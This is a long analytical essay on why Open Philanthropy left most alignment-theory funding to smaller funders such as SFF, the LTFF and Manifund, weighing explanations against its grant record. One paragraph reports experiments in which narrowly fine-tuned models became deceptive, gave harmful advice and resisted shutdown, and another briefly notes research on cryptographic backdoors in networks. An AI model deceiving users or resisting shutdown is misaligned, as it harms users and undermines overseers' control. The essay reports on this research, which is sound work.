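# Why Open Philanthropy Left Most Alignment Theory to Smaller Funders

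## Open Philanthropy, alignment theory and the smaller funders

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI safety. It has funded AI safety since 2015, but after 2020 it gave little directly to the branch called alignment theory, which is the mathematical and conceptual study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Alignment theorists have drawn much of their support from funders a tenth of Open Philanthropy's size or smaller.

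### How Open Philanthropy gives money away

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, a software company. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, so Open Philanthropy's employees find and investigate funding opportunities and recommend grants, most of which Good Ventures pays for. Other donors have begun to contribute substantial sums. The organisation directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Tuna and Moskovitz still provided roughly four-fifths of the total.

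AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Open Philanthropy funds. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it chooses causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress more money could buy). Within a cause, staff look for the most expected good per dollar. For lead poisoning, they can measure lead in spices, paint and blood. They have no comparable measure for the probability of a global catastrophe, so there they rely on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking the candidates against one another. Decisions depend a good deal on the judgement of individual programme officers.

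Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of AI safety funding, reports that most grants start with the staff's own search rather than an application. The organisation has also issued requests for proposals, which are public calls describing the work it wants. The chief executive's letter states a rule for choosing grants that leaves the method open: "if an opportunity clears the cost-effectiveness bar, you should fund it."

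### How large it is beside the others

Three smaller funders recur in the history of alignment theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. Manifund, which also compiles the bulletin, is a website founded in 2023 where people post projects publicly and donors fund them. The first two columns of figures below are Manifund's estimates for 2025, and the last is calculated from them by division.

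| Funder | Giving in 2025 | Grants or projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $41,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | 20 | $58,000 |

These numbers are rough, and the compilers say many are best guesses. For Coefficient Giving, they added up two funds in its public database, which omits some large AI grants. One of the two funds also covers catastrophic risks in general. The SFF figure is for a whole grant round, including $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a project that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The LTFF gave less than usual in 2025, after giving $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair of the fund, reports that it gave about $9.1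 million at its busiest, from March 2022 to March 2023.

No plausible correction would change the order of the funders in the table. But the ratio of nearly twelve to one between Open Philanthropy and SFF overstates the gap in research funding, because Open Philanthropy's total includes policy, security and training programmes. By Coefficient Giving's count, it spent $46 million on technical AI safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. SFF gave about $41 million in 2024 for all purposes, including policy. So Open Philanthropy's lead in technical work was much narrower before 2025 than it has been since.

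Even so, a small share of its budget would have made a large difference in a small field. Five per cent of the 2025 technical budget is close to $8 million, more than Manifund and the LTFF together gave in total that year.

### What alignment theory is

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Alignment theory is the part of this research that relies on mathematics and conceptual argument. Two kinds of alignment theory matter most here, and they differ in how closely they relate to current AI systems.

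*Agent foundations* is the theory of idealised reasoning, decision and agency, independent of how AI is built. A standard problem is how an agent should reason about a successor smarter than itself. Suppose an AI system can design its own replacement, and its goal will survive only if the replacement shares it. The system can't check this by predicting the replacement's every move, just as a club chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because a player who could would play as well as the grandmaster. The system therefore has to trust the replacement's reasoning as a whole.

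Suppose an agent and its successor both act only on what they can prove in a formal system T that includes arithmetic. To trust its successor, the agent would like to prove, for every claim P, that if T proves P then P is true. Löb's theorem (1955) shows that T can prove this only for claims it already proves. An agent reasoning in T therefore can't give blanket trust to a successor that also reasons in T. It could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor could trust only one that used a still weaker system, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. It doesn't depend on neural networks, which is a large part of why it appeals to some researchers and why other people have doubts about it.

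*Theory of deep learning* starts from neural networks and addresses, among other things, why a trained network generalises one way and not another. A network that learns to recognise cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass might respond to the animal or to the grass. Either way it labels every training picture correctly, and the difference appears only when someone shows it a cow on a beach. The similar worry for alignment is that a system might learn, instead of the goal its developers intended, a stand-in that matches that goal throughout training but diverges from it later.

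Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, offers a partial answer for an idealised learner that updates by the rules of probability. After *n* examples, each candidate solution scores roughly *nL* + *λ* log *n*, and the learner favours the lowest score. *L* is the solution's average error on the training data, and *λ*, the learning coefficient, is larger when the network's internal settings need finer tuning to stay close to that solution. If responding to cows and responding to grass fit the data equally well, the first term is the same for both, so the learner favours the solution with the smaller *λ*. If one solution fits a little better but needs finer tuning, the learner favours the other at first and switches as the data grow, because *n* grows faster than log *n*. Real training procedures differ from this ideal learner, and how much of the result carries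 over is an open research question.

*Empirical alignment*, by contrast, proceeds mainly by experiment on existing AI models. In one well-known line of work, researchers take a finished language model, train it further on a single narrow antisocial task, and then test it on unrelated matters. According to Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety, the model can become deceptive, give harmful advice, sympathise with extremists and resist shutdown, though nobody trained it to do any of those things. Such an experiment can take months and yields a result that others can repeat. It needs no prior theory of why the narrow training spreads, although the finding gives researchers a clear reason to look for one.

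The border between theory and experiment isn't sharp, and some groups work on both sides of it. Three organisations nonetheless stand for theory in most discussions of its funding:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did much of the founding work on agent foundations, including the work on successors, and since 2024 has put most of its effort into policy and public warnings.
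- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for formal explanations of what a network computes, precise enough to predict when an unfamiliar input would trigger extreme behaviour.
- Timaeus, which started in 2023, uses singular learning theory to study how training data and a model's architecture determine the way it generalises, as the grant description on Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* puts it.

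### How the smaller funders decide

SFF evaluates applications using a panel of recommenders and software, in a procedure it calls the S-Process. In 2025 there were twelve recommenders, six in a main track and three each in tracks named for fairness and freedom. For each application, a recommender draws a curve that shows how much good the first dollars would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how far he wants to defer to each. The software combines these curves into proposed grants, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments.

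The procedure favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everyone is excited to fund, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In that round, PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into alignment, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, of which the three freedom-track recommenders accounted for $1,002,000. SFF's simulated recommender, which averages everybody's curves, allotted PIBBSS nothing. The choice of recommenders therefore matters a great deal, and theory has been well represented. Two of the six main-track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI.

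The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a small fund with part-time managers. Its typical grant was between $10,000 and $150,000, often to one person with a project. Its outgoing managers recall in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund relied on the judgement of people who spent most of their working time on research, policy or running organisations. They reasoned that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about a field. But when the fund advertised for a full-time chair, it conceded that relying wholly on part-timers made it hard to plan or to move quickly. In total it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, its parent organisation. SFF recommended about the same amount in 2025 alone.

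Manifund gives individuals a budget and lets them make grants on their own judgement, a practice known as regranting. Many regrantors do this alongside jobs at AI companies or research groups. Regrantors don't need a committee's approval, their grants are public, and the money can arrive within days. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million of the $6 million that moved through the site in 2025. The argument for regranting is that no one can see every opportunity, so a researcher who knows the right people will notice a few good ones that a professional misses. Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, which received its first $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023.

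At SFF and Manifund, one convinced person with a budget or a strong enough curve can get an unusual project started. This system will fund more odd ideas, including some bad ones, than a large staff that ranks candidates against one another. So a grant from a smaller funder is weak evidence that a theorist's work was worth funding, and the lack of a grant from Open Philanthropy is weak evidence that it wasn't.

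The division of labour has recently become less clear. In 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round, and Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation with a large theory programme. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. Coefficient Giving evidently had far more money available for theory than any smaller funder could provide, yet for most of the years before 2026 it left much of this work to them.

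## Possible explanations and what each predicts

Every explanation on offer predicts low spending on theory, so the low spending alone can't show why Open Philanthropy held back. The details of the pattern are more useful. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, Wang (2026) discusses how social scientists establish the cause of a single event, and argues that different causes can lead to the same general outcome but typically produce different details. A shortage of staff and a considered doubt about theory would both make theory grants rare, but they would lead to different grantmaking once more staff arrived.

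### Comparative advantage

The argument from comparative advantage is that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. Open Philanthropy's staff might judge theory better than anyone at the LTFF and still be right to leave it alone, because they could use the same hour to move a large sum to an organisation that only a large funder can support. A part-time manager at a small fund who spends that hour on theory gives up only the time to work on another small grant.

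If this was the reason, hiring more staff shouldn't change much, since the new people would also have better uses for their time. The large funder should also help the small ones pay for theory, because the argument holds only if somebody does the work. Open Philanthropy has sometimes helped small funders. In August 2023 it offered the LTFF two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). It also lists two grants to EA Funds, totaling $5.0 million, for running costs and for regranting by the LTFF and a sister fund. The match may account for much of that sum, and neither fund had to spend the money on theory.

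Outside AI, Open Philanthropy has delegated on a far larger scale. Devex reported in *Gates, USAID among Open Philanthropy's $150M regrant contest winners* that Open Philanthropy gave $150 million to four other grantmakers, including the Gates Foundation, to expand existing programmes without duplicating them. The average share, $37.5 million, is more than the LTFF gave away in its whole existence. If comparative advantage was Open Philanthropy's main reason for leaving theory alone, one would expect it to have made similar, if smaller, grants to other funders for theory.

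In *Partner With Us*, Open Philanthropy said it generally prefers to fund work that other funders neglect. If it stayed out of theory because smaller funders were already supporting the field adequately, we would expect it to have funded theory whenever they ran short of money.

### Limited capacity

Perhaps Open Philanthropy wanted to fund more theory but lacked the staff. Writing as one of its grantmakers, Mendel (2025) distinguishes between lacking the time to think about an area and lacking the expertise to tell good proposals from bad (*three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*). Any competent new colleague would ease a shortage of time. But if the shortage was of expertise, theory grants should rise only after someone able to judge them joins, and soon after that.

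Staff time matters a great deal because a small grant can take nearly as long to investigate as a large one. Suppose a theorist asks for $80,000 and the investigation takes 40 hours, while an organisation asks for $2 million and the investigation takes 80. The theory grant distributes $2,000 per hour of staff time, and the organisation's grant distributes $25,000. If staff time is the only constraint, the theory grant has to do 12.5 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of that time.

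The example is invented, but $25,000 an hour is realistic. Mendel expected his team of three investigators to make over $140 million in grants in 2025. At 2,000 working hours each, that comes to about $23,000 an hour. The true figure was probably higher, because the team had tripled during the year and so had fewer total hours than this calculation assumes.

The multiple of 12.5 is a ceiling, though, because spending money now always means giving up some good it could do later. Suppose the $2 million grant is only just worth making, and that money accounts for a fraction *m* of what the funder gives up to make it and staff time accounts for the rest. Per dollar, the theory grant uses 12.5 times as much staff time, so it has to do *m* + 12.5(1 − *m*) times as much good. That is 6.75 times as much if money and time each account for half, and 2.15 times as much if money accounts for nine-tenths.

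An $80,000 experiment faces the same obstacle as a theory grant of that size, but a theory institute that asks for $2 million doesn't. So a shortage of hours predicts few small grants of any kind, and it's a poor explanation for passing over a large theory organisation. Even if the $160 million grant to Resolution took 1,000 hours to investigate, that would be $160,000 granted for each hour of investigation.

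Hiring, the obvious remedy, is hard because a new grantmaker can use up the time they were hired to save. The former chair of the LTFF recalls in the discussion of *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that weaker evaluators sometimes missed important considerations. She didn't know how far to trust their summaries, so she felt compelled to read the full applications herself.

Delegation is a better remedy than ignoring the field. The funder could spend the same 80 hours choosing regrantors and give them the $2 million, enough for 25 grants of $80,000. Investigating all 25 itself would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year. By delegating, it still moves $25,000 an hour, so theory no longer has to be 12.5 times as good as the alternative. If the regrantors' choices do half as much good as its own staff's would, theory has to be only twice as good as the alternative.

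Regrantors who work in the field also start out knowing much of what an outsider would spend those 40 hours learning. Manifund adds that regrantors can offer money before anyone applies, and that programme officers at large funders are often too busy to give grantees much help.

A funder that can't tell good theory from bad may also struggle to choose delegates who can. The LTFF's former chair guessed that switching her fund to regranting would by default miss a number of good grants that came in through its application form. But choosing a few delegates is easier than judging every proposal, and a funder can limit the damage from one bad choice by dividing its money among several. A funder that believed in theory and lacked only time therefore had good reason to delegate the grantmaking. If it didn't delegate, a shortage of time is at best part of the explanation.

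### Considered scepticism

A sceptical funder has examined theory and concluded that it probably won't help align real systems, and there is a serious case for this view. Löb's theorem creates an obstacle for agents that act only on what they can prove, but nobody builds today's AI systems that way. Singular learning theory describes an ideal learner that real training only partly resembles. Experiments rarely show theorists quickly that they've gone wrong, so talented people can work on a research programme for years before anyone knows whether it was on the right track. Work that needs decades will also come too late if very capable AI is only a few years off.

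Doubting that theory will succeed isn't quite enough reason to pass on it, however, because a funder that backs long shots should pay for research with a one-in-twenty chance of success if success would be valuable enough. The sceptic also has to believe that the next dollar does more good in experiments, even after all the money already going there.

Someone who reached this view by studying the field would probably have written down their reasons, if only in internal memos. Refusals should continue even when staff have plenty of time. They should also be selective, since the doubts about relevance apply much more strongly to agent foundations than to theory of deep learning. New results should change the policy. For example, if a theorem about learning correctly predicted how a trained network would behave on unfamiliar inputs, this person would want to fund more work like it.

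### A blind spot

A funder can overlook good theory without anyone being careless. If most of its grantmakers trained in experimental machine learning, they know who the good experimenters are and can quickly recognise a well-designed experiment. When a stranger with no doctorate and few published papers sends them a proposal in agent foundations, written in a vocabulary they don't use, they may fall back on credentials or the opinion of colleagues with the same training, and turn it down. In other cases they never receive a proposal, because they look for projects among people they already know, and these cases don't appear in any count of rejections.

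The most convincing evidence would be a list of strong proposals that Open Philanthropy missed or rejected and that later did well. Such a list is easy to bias because small funders like to mention their successes. A fair count would also include the projects that Open Philanthropy was right to avoid.

Consistent disagreement from outside experts would also be evidence, but how strong it is depends on who they are. Theorists who live on grants would probably call for more theory funding whether or not the field deserved it, so the same view from a mathematician or an experimentalist with nothing to gain would be stronger evidence.

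Small funders can have blind spots too. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the LTFF, wrote in a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that managers relied heavily on personal networks, which made applicants they knew much more likely to get money. A funder surrounded by theorists could overrate theory, just as one surrounded by experimenters could underrate it. So a disagreement between Open Philanthropy and smaller funders doesn't show which of them had the blind spot.

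### Too few projects, or a restriction by the donor

Open Philanthropy may also have found little to fund. Peter Favaloro, who was building a second technical grantmaking team there, said that when staff looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2025) says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. Neither was speaking specifically about theory.

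If good theory projects were scarce, small funders should have had trouble finding them too. But *EA Funds organisational update* estimates that in 2023, even with Open Philanthropy's match, the LTFF would have to turn away about $640,000 a month in projects it thought deserved money. The LTFF may have set a lower standard than Open Philanthropy, and the estimate covers the fund's whole portfolio without separating out theory.

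Funders also affect the supply of projects. Mendel says the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something more ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. A funder that doesn't have such conversations with theorists will see fewer ambitious theory proposals, and may conclude that there aren't any.

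Another possible explanation is the donor, Good Ventures, which can decline to fund a grant. In *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation said that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, worth less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and by default wouldn't enter new causes in the near term. If a restriction like this kept theory out, theory grants should fall from the date of the decision, and Open Philanthropy's staff should keep recommending theory to other donors. Over time a restriction can become a blind spot, because staff have little reason to keep looking for projects they know the donor won't fund.

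The table sets out the predictions, with an observation that would weigh against each explanation.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would weigh against it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | Theory stays with small funders even after the large one hires, and the large one helps them pay | Small funders run short of money for theory and the large one doesn't help |
| Limited capacity | Theory grants rise soon after someone able to judge them arrives | Qualified staff arrive and theory grants stay flat |
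| Considered scepticism | Written reasons exist, refusals continue despite ample staff, and new scientific results change the policy | Theory grants rise after a hire, with no new result to prompt them |
| Blind spot | Staff miss strong proposals or judge them on credentials, and outsiders with relevant expertise disagree consistently | Independent experts review the rejected proposals and mostly agree with the decisions |
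| Too few projects | Small funders also struggle to find good theory to support | Good theory proposals go unfunded everywhere |
| Donor's restriction | Theory grants fall on a particular date, and staff recommend theory to other donors | The donor pays for theory whenever staff recommend it |

### How far one observation should shift belief

Most of these observations could occur under more than one explanation, so the question is how much more likely one explanation makes them than another. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend a form of Bayes' rule that compares two explanations, A and B, directly:

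odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the observation if A is true ÷ probability of the observation if B is true)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose theory grants rise within a year of a funder hiring someone able to judge them. With invented numbers, the probability of this might be 0.7 if limited capacity had been holding theory back, and 0.2 if scepticism had. The ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, so the observation multiplies the odds of capacity against scepticism by 3.5.

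A reader's conclusion depends on their starting odds. Someone who considered only these two explanations and thought them equally likely would now give capacity a probability of 78 per cent. Someone who had favoured scepticism by four to one would raise capacity from 20 per cent to 47. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can report the ratio and let readers supply their own starting odds, since people who start with very different odds may still agree on which explanation the evidence favours.

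They also insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals instead of with its negation. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, the rise in theory grants distinguishes capacity from scepticism fairly well, but a blind spot might also disappear when a theorist joins the staff. If the probability of the rise under a blind spot is 0.6, the ratio is about 1.2, which hardly distinguishes capacity from a blind spot.

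Suppose the second observation is a grantmaker saying that theory grants rose because the team finally had someone to assess them. We would expect to hear this if capacity had been the limit. But given the first observation, that grants rose just after a hire, the grantmaker might well say it under the other explanations too, and a funder that is recruiting has a reason to emphasise its need for staff. Multiplying in a second large ratio would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

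Fairfield and Charman warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness. Someone else could defend 0.5 and 0.3 for the hiring example, which would reduce the ratio from 3.5 to about 1.7. The method still helps show where people disagree. Two people who both expect a rise under limited capacity may disagree only about how often a sceptical funder would hire a theorist and then follow their advice.

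### When several explanations are true at once

The calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but all of them could be partly true. Open Philanthropy could have been short of staff, doubtful about agent foundations and unaware of some good work on deep learning in the same year. Fairfield and Charman address a similar problem with presidents who break promises to protect domestic industry. A president may want to serve voters' real interests, to profit personally from open markets, or both. They distinguish five mutually exclusive possibilities: predominantly the public motive, mostly the public motive, both about equally, mostly the private motive, and predominantly the private motive. One could do the same with capacity and scepticism but, as they point out, would then have to define the difference between "predominantly" and "mostly".

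One way to measure a cause's importance is to estimate how much more theory a funder would have supported without it, all else equal, but this can mislead when causes work together. Suppose a theory grant needs both a grantmaker who can judge it and leaders who believe theory matters. If both are missing, supplying only one produces no grants, so neither absence seems to matter on its own, even though fixing both would greatly increase the funding.

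Scepticism about theory can also be the underlying cause of a funder's limited capacity to assess it. If the funder's leaders decided early that theory was unpromising, they would recruit experimentalists, and some years later the staff could truthfully say that nobody there was able to assess theory proposals. Recruitment records would help distinguish the two explanations. If the funder had advertised for theory specialists and failed to find them, that would suggest the shortage didn't come from scepticism.

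Grantmakers may also come to doubt a proposal because they can't follow it, and then write down sincere reasons for that doubt. So written reasons don't rule out a blind spot. It matters whether the reasons address the best work in the field, and whether anyone who understood that work had a chance to answer them.

Comparative advantage predicts Open Philanthropy's offer to match donations to the LTFF, but it may not have been the only motive. Claire Zabel, the Open Philanthropy programme officer who explained the offer in *EA Funds organisational update*, wrote that supporting other grantmakers was partly a guard against "our own potential blindspots". A funder that knows it probably overlooks some things, but not which ones, can pay other people to look for them.

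The recent rise in theory funding is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In 2026, besides the grant to Resolution, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. By then the organisation had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. The organisation was also hiring aggressively and expected new donors to enter the field, and its head of AI safety grantmaking had come to expect powerful AI sooner. Shorter investigations would relieve a shortage of hours, while more money would lower the standard that a theory grant had to meet. Expecting powerful AI sooner would, on the usual sceptical argument, have counted against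 slow theoretical work, yet theory funding rose. Mendel's arrival in late 2024 is a somewhat better test, since he came from mathematical theory, but the team also tripled in size over the following year.

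## The grant record from 2016 to 2025

From 2017 to 2021, Open Philanthropy was the main supporter of MIRI, then the leading agent foundations group. Its direct funding of alignment theory dwindled between 2022 and 2024 and recovered somewhat in 2025.

### Direct grants to theory

The table lists the grants that clearly went to theory, judging by the recipient or the stated purpose.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose |
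|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | Agent foundations and machine learning research |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | General support |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years | General support |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | 2 years | General support |
| March 2022 | ARC | $265,000 | Not stated | General support |
| November 2022 | ARC | $1,250,000 | 2 years | General support |
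| By January 2024 | AI Alignment Awards | $75,000 | 18 months | Contest on the shutdown problem |
| January 2025 | Timaeus | $1,557,000 | Not stated | Operating expenses |
| May 2025 | University of Texas at Austin | $1,650,000 | 3 years | Complexity theory and AI safety |

These grants total $19.4 million, and three-quarters of that went to MIRI before March 2020. Recipients can spend general support as they see fit, so the MIRI figures overstate spending on agent foundations. Even the 2016 grant covered machine learning research too, according to MIRI (2016).

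MIRI came to depend heavily on this money. In 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget despite continuing doubts about the research. MIRI (2020) calculated that the 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy was then the main funder of agent foundations. MIRI announced a $100,000 grant from the LTFF at the same time, one seventy-seventh the size of Open Philanthropy's.

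Public records list two amounts for the 2020 grant. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, which is $1.46 million less than MIRI received. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was supposed to provide the difference through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later abandoned the partnership, and other funders paid instead.

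Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.5 million in 2022. Its description of the March grant said ARC was developing alignment strategies that industry could adopt immediately and scale to future systems. Its November description similarly stressed techniques that could work in existing machine learning systems. The theoretical work was therefore meant to lead to practical applications. ARC also had a team testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which became the separate organisation METR in 2023, and some of the general support may have paid for that work.

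Open Philanthropy disclosed no conflict of interest in either description. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2016, as MIRI mentioned when announcing its own grant that year. The funder therefore already knew him, though that doesn't establish a conflict in 2022. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants to ARC still contained only these two.

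Good Ventures' website combines two January 2025 grants to Timaeus into one entry. Manifund's regrantors had first supported the group seventeen months earlier. The Texas grant went to a group led by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* dates it to May 2025. According to Good Ventures, the grant supports research that connects AI safety with computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

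In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson said he would use the money to build a group of students and postdoctoral researchers to study how to interpret neural networks, how networks behave on data unlike their training data, and cryptographic backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone could plant in a network and that may be computationally infeasible to find. He also wanted the group to act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with problems in theoretical computer science. Some of his students were already working closely with ARC, so Open Philanthropy was paying for a group that contributed to ARC's research, although ARC had no new grant.

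Counting grants by award date makes the decline seem to start earlier than it did, because MIRI was still receiving money in 2021. If each grant is spread evenly over its term, direct support for theory was about $4.4 million a year in 2020 and 2021. In 2023 and most of 2024 it was about 85 per cent lower, at less than $0.7 million a year. The two grants of 2025 total $3.2 million, about 2 per cent of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving says it spent on technical AI safety that year.

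Open Philanthropy had plenty of money for experimental work when its support for MIRI ended. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $14.5 million in April 2022, shared among at least 24 recipients, most of them university researchers. This round was almost as large as the four MIRI grants combined.

### Grants that are hard to classify

Several other grants could count as theory, depending on what the recipients did with them.

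- Longterm Wiki's *University of Maryland — Research on Neural Network Generalization* lists $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. People study that question by experiment as well as by theory. Open Philanthropy had invited applications from researchers who lost funding when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, so another funder had found this project first.
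- Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* lists $885,000 over two years, awarded in December 2024, for research and field-building led by Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox. The description doesn't specify the kind of research.
- Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (Barrett and Viteri)* lists $153,820 for alignment research by a professor and a student, again without further detail.
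- Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing — Research Exploration* records $100,000 for a non-profit that studies formal specifications, which are mathematically precise statements of what a system should do. The money was for exploring topics and preparing proposals.
- Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn independent AI alignment research* records $19,231 for one person's technical work.

Together these come to about $1.5 million, and including all of them would raise direct theory funding since 2020 from $4.8 million to $6.3 million. Open Philanthropy also gave Johns Hopkins University $55,000 for early research by Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard on the principles behind neural network training, which is too little to affect these totals.

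### How a committee set the MIRI grants

A single programme officer at Open Philanthropy usually investigated a grant and recommended an amount. For the MIRI grants of 2019 and 2020, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount instead. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and several of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees belonged to it.

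Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. The members read the organisations' submissions and discussed, among other things, how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then divided a set budget among the grantees and could save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the results.

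Averaging gives a single enthusiast a lot of influence. Suppose five members each divide $10 million, and four would give an institute $1 million while the fifth would give it $6 million. The institute receives the average, $2 million, which is twice what four of the members wanted. Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority or consensus decisions partly to leave room for this kind of individual judgement.

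The size of a grant also depended on the budget and the other candidates. If the budget doubled and every member kept the same proportions, MIRI's grant would double even if nobody thought better of its research. The committee dealt with large grantees from the effective altruism community, so its members were probably comparing MIRI with other organisations in that community rather than with university machine learning laboratories. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of whether they thought another dollar would do more good in theory or in experiments.

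The jump from $2.7 million in 2019 to $7.7 million in 2020 is therefore a poor measure of growing confidence in agent foundations. Open Philanthropy said in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the amount. It repeated this in 2020. The jump also looks larger than it was because the 2017 grant was still running in 2019. Spread over their terms, the 2017 and 2019 grants together gave MIRI about $2.6 million a year, so the increase to $4.38 million a year was about 70 per cent.

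Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had found it hard to understand each grantee's strengths and weaknesses well enough to oversee it properly, and it believed that other donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations were. The MIRI grants show that informed people were willing to spend a lot on the organisation, but not that anyone had recently examined its mathematics and approved of it.

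Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022, two years after awarding MIRI's last two-year grant, and gave its work to teams focused on building the field and the effective altruism community. It made no further general-support grant to MIRI. A donor's restriction would also make funding fall on a particular date, but the procedure used for MIRI's two latest grants ended just as a renewal would have come due. The grant records don't show whether MIRI asked for a renewal.

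### What the 2024 portfolio contained

In late October 2024, an outside observer counted $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year in Open Philanthropy's grants database. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do, accounted for 68 per cent. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single request for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The observer put the rest under interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network), robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and other approaches. The observer classified most grants by name alone and warned of possible errors.

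Mendel later wrote in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that Open Philanthropy's technical team had made $40 million in grants in 2024. This is higher than the earlier count, but the two figures are compatible. When the count appeared, one of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers replied that it was a modest underestimate, because two months of the year remained and the website didn't yet list every approved grant. At the same monthly pace, the full-year total would have been about $34 million, and late listings or a busy end to the year could easily account for the other $6 million.

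Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical AI safety in 2024 is even higher, at $46 million, possibly because other teams also funded technical work. Mendel's $40 million is unrelated to the roughly $40 million that *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* offered for the following year.

The 68 per cent is a share of $28 million, or about $19 million, and excludes the missing $12 million. If none of the missing money went to evaluations, their share of the whole year was 48 per cent, and if all of it did, their share was 78 per cent. Evaluations therefore took about half of the money or more, which left between $9 million and $21 million for all other technical work.

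The observer also estimated that technical funding other than evaluations had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022. That estimate is too high because it omits some grants, but even if all $12 million of them went to work other than evaluations, this funding still fell by more than half. So theory declined alongside much of the experimental research. An objection to theory alone wouldn't explain this wider decline, but a small team putting most of its effort into one call for proposals would explain it fairly well, as would a deliberate preference for evaluations over all other research.

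### Money that reached theorists indirectly

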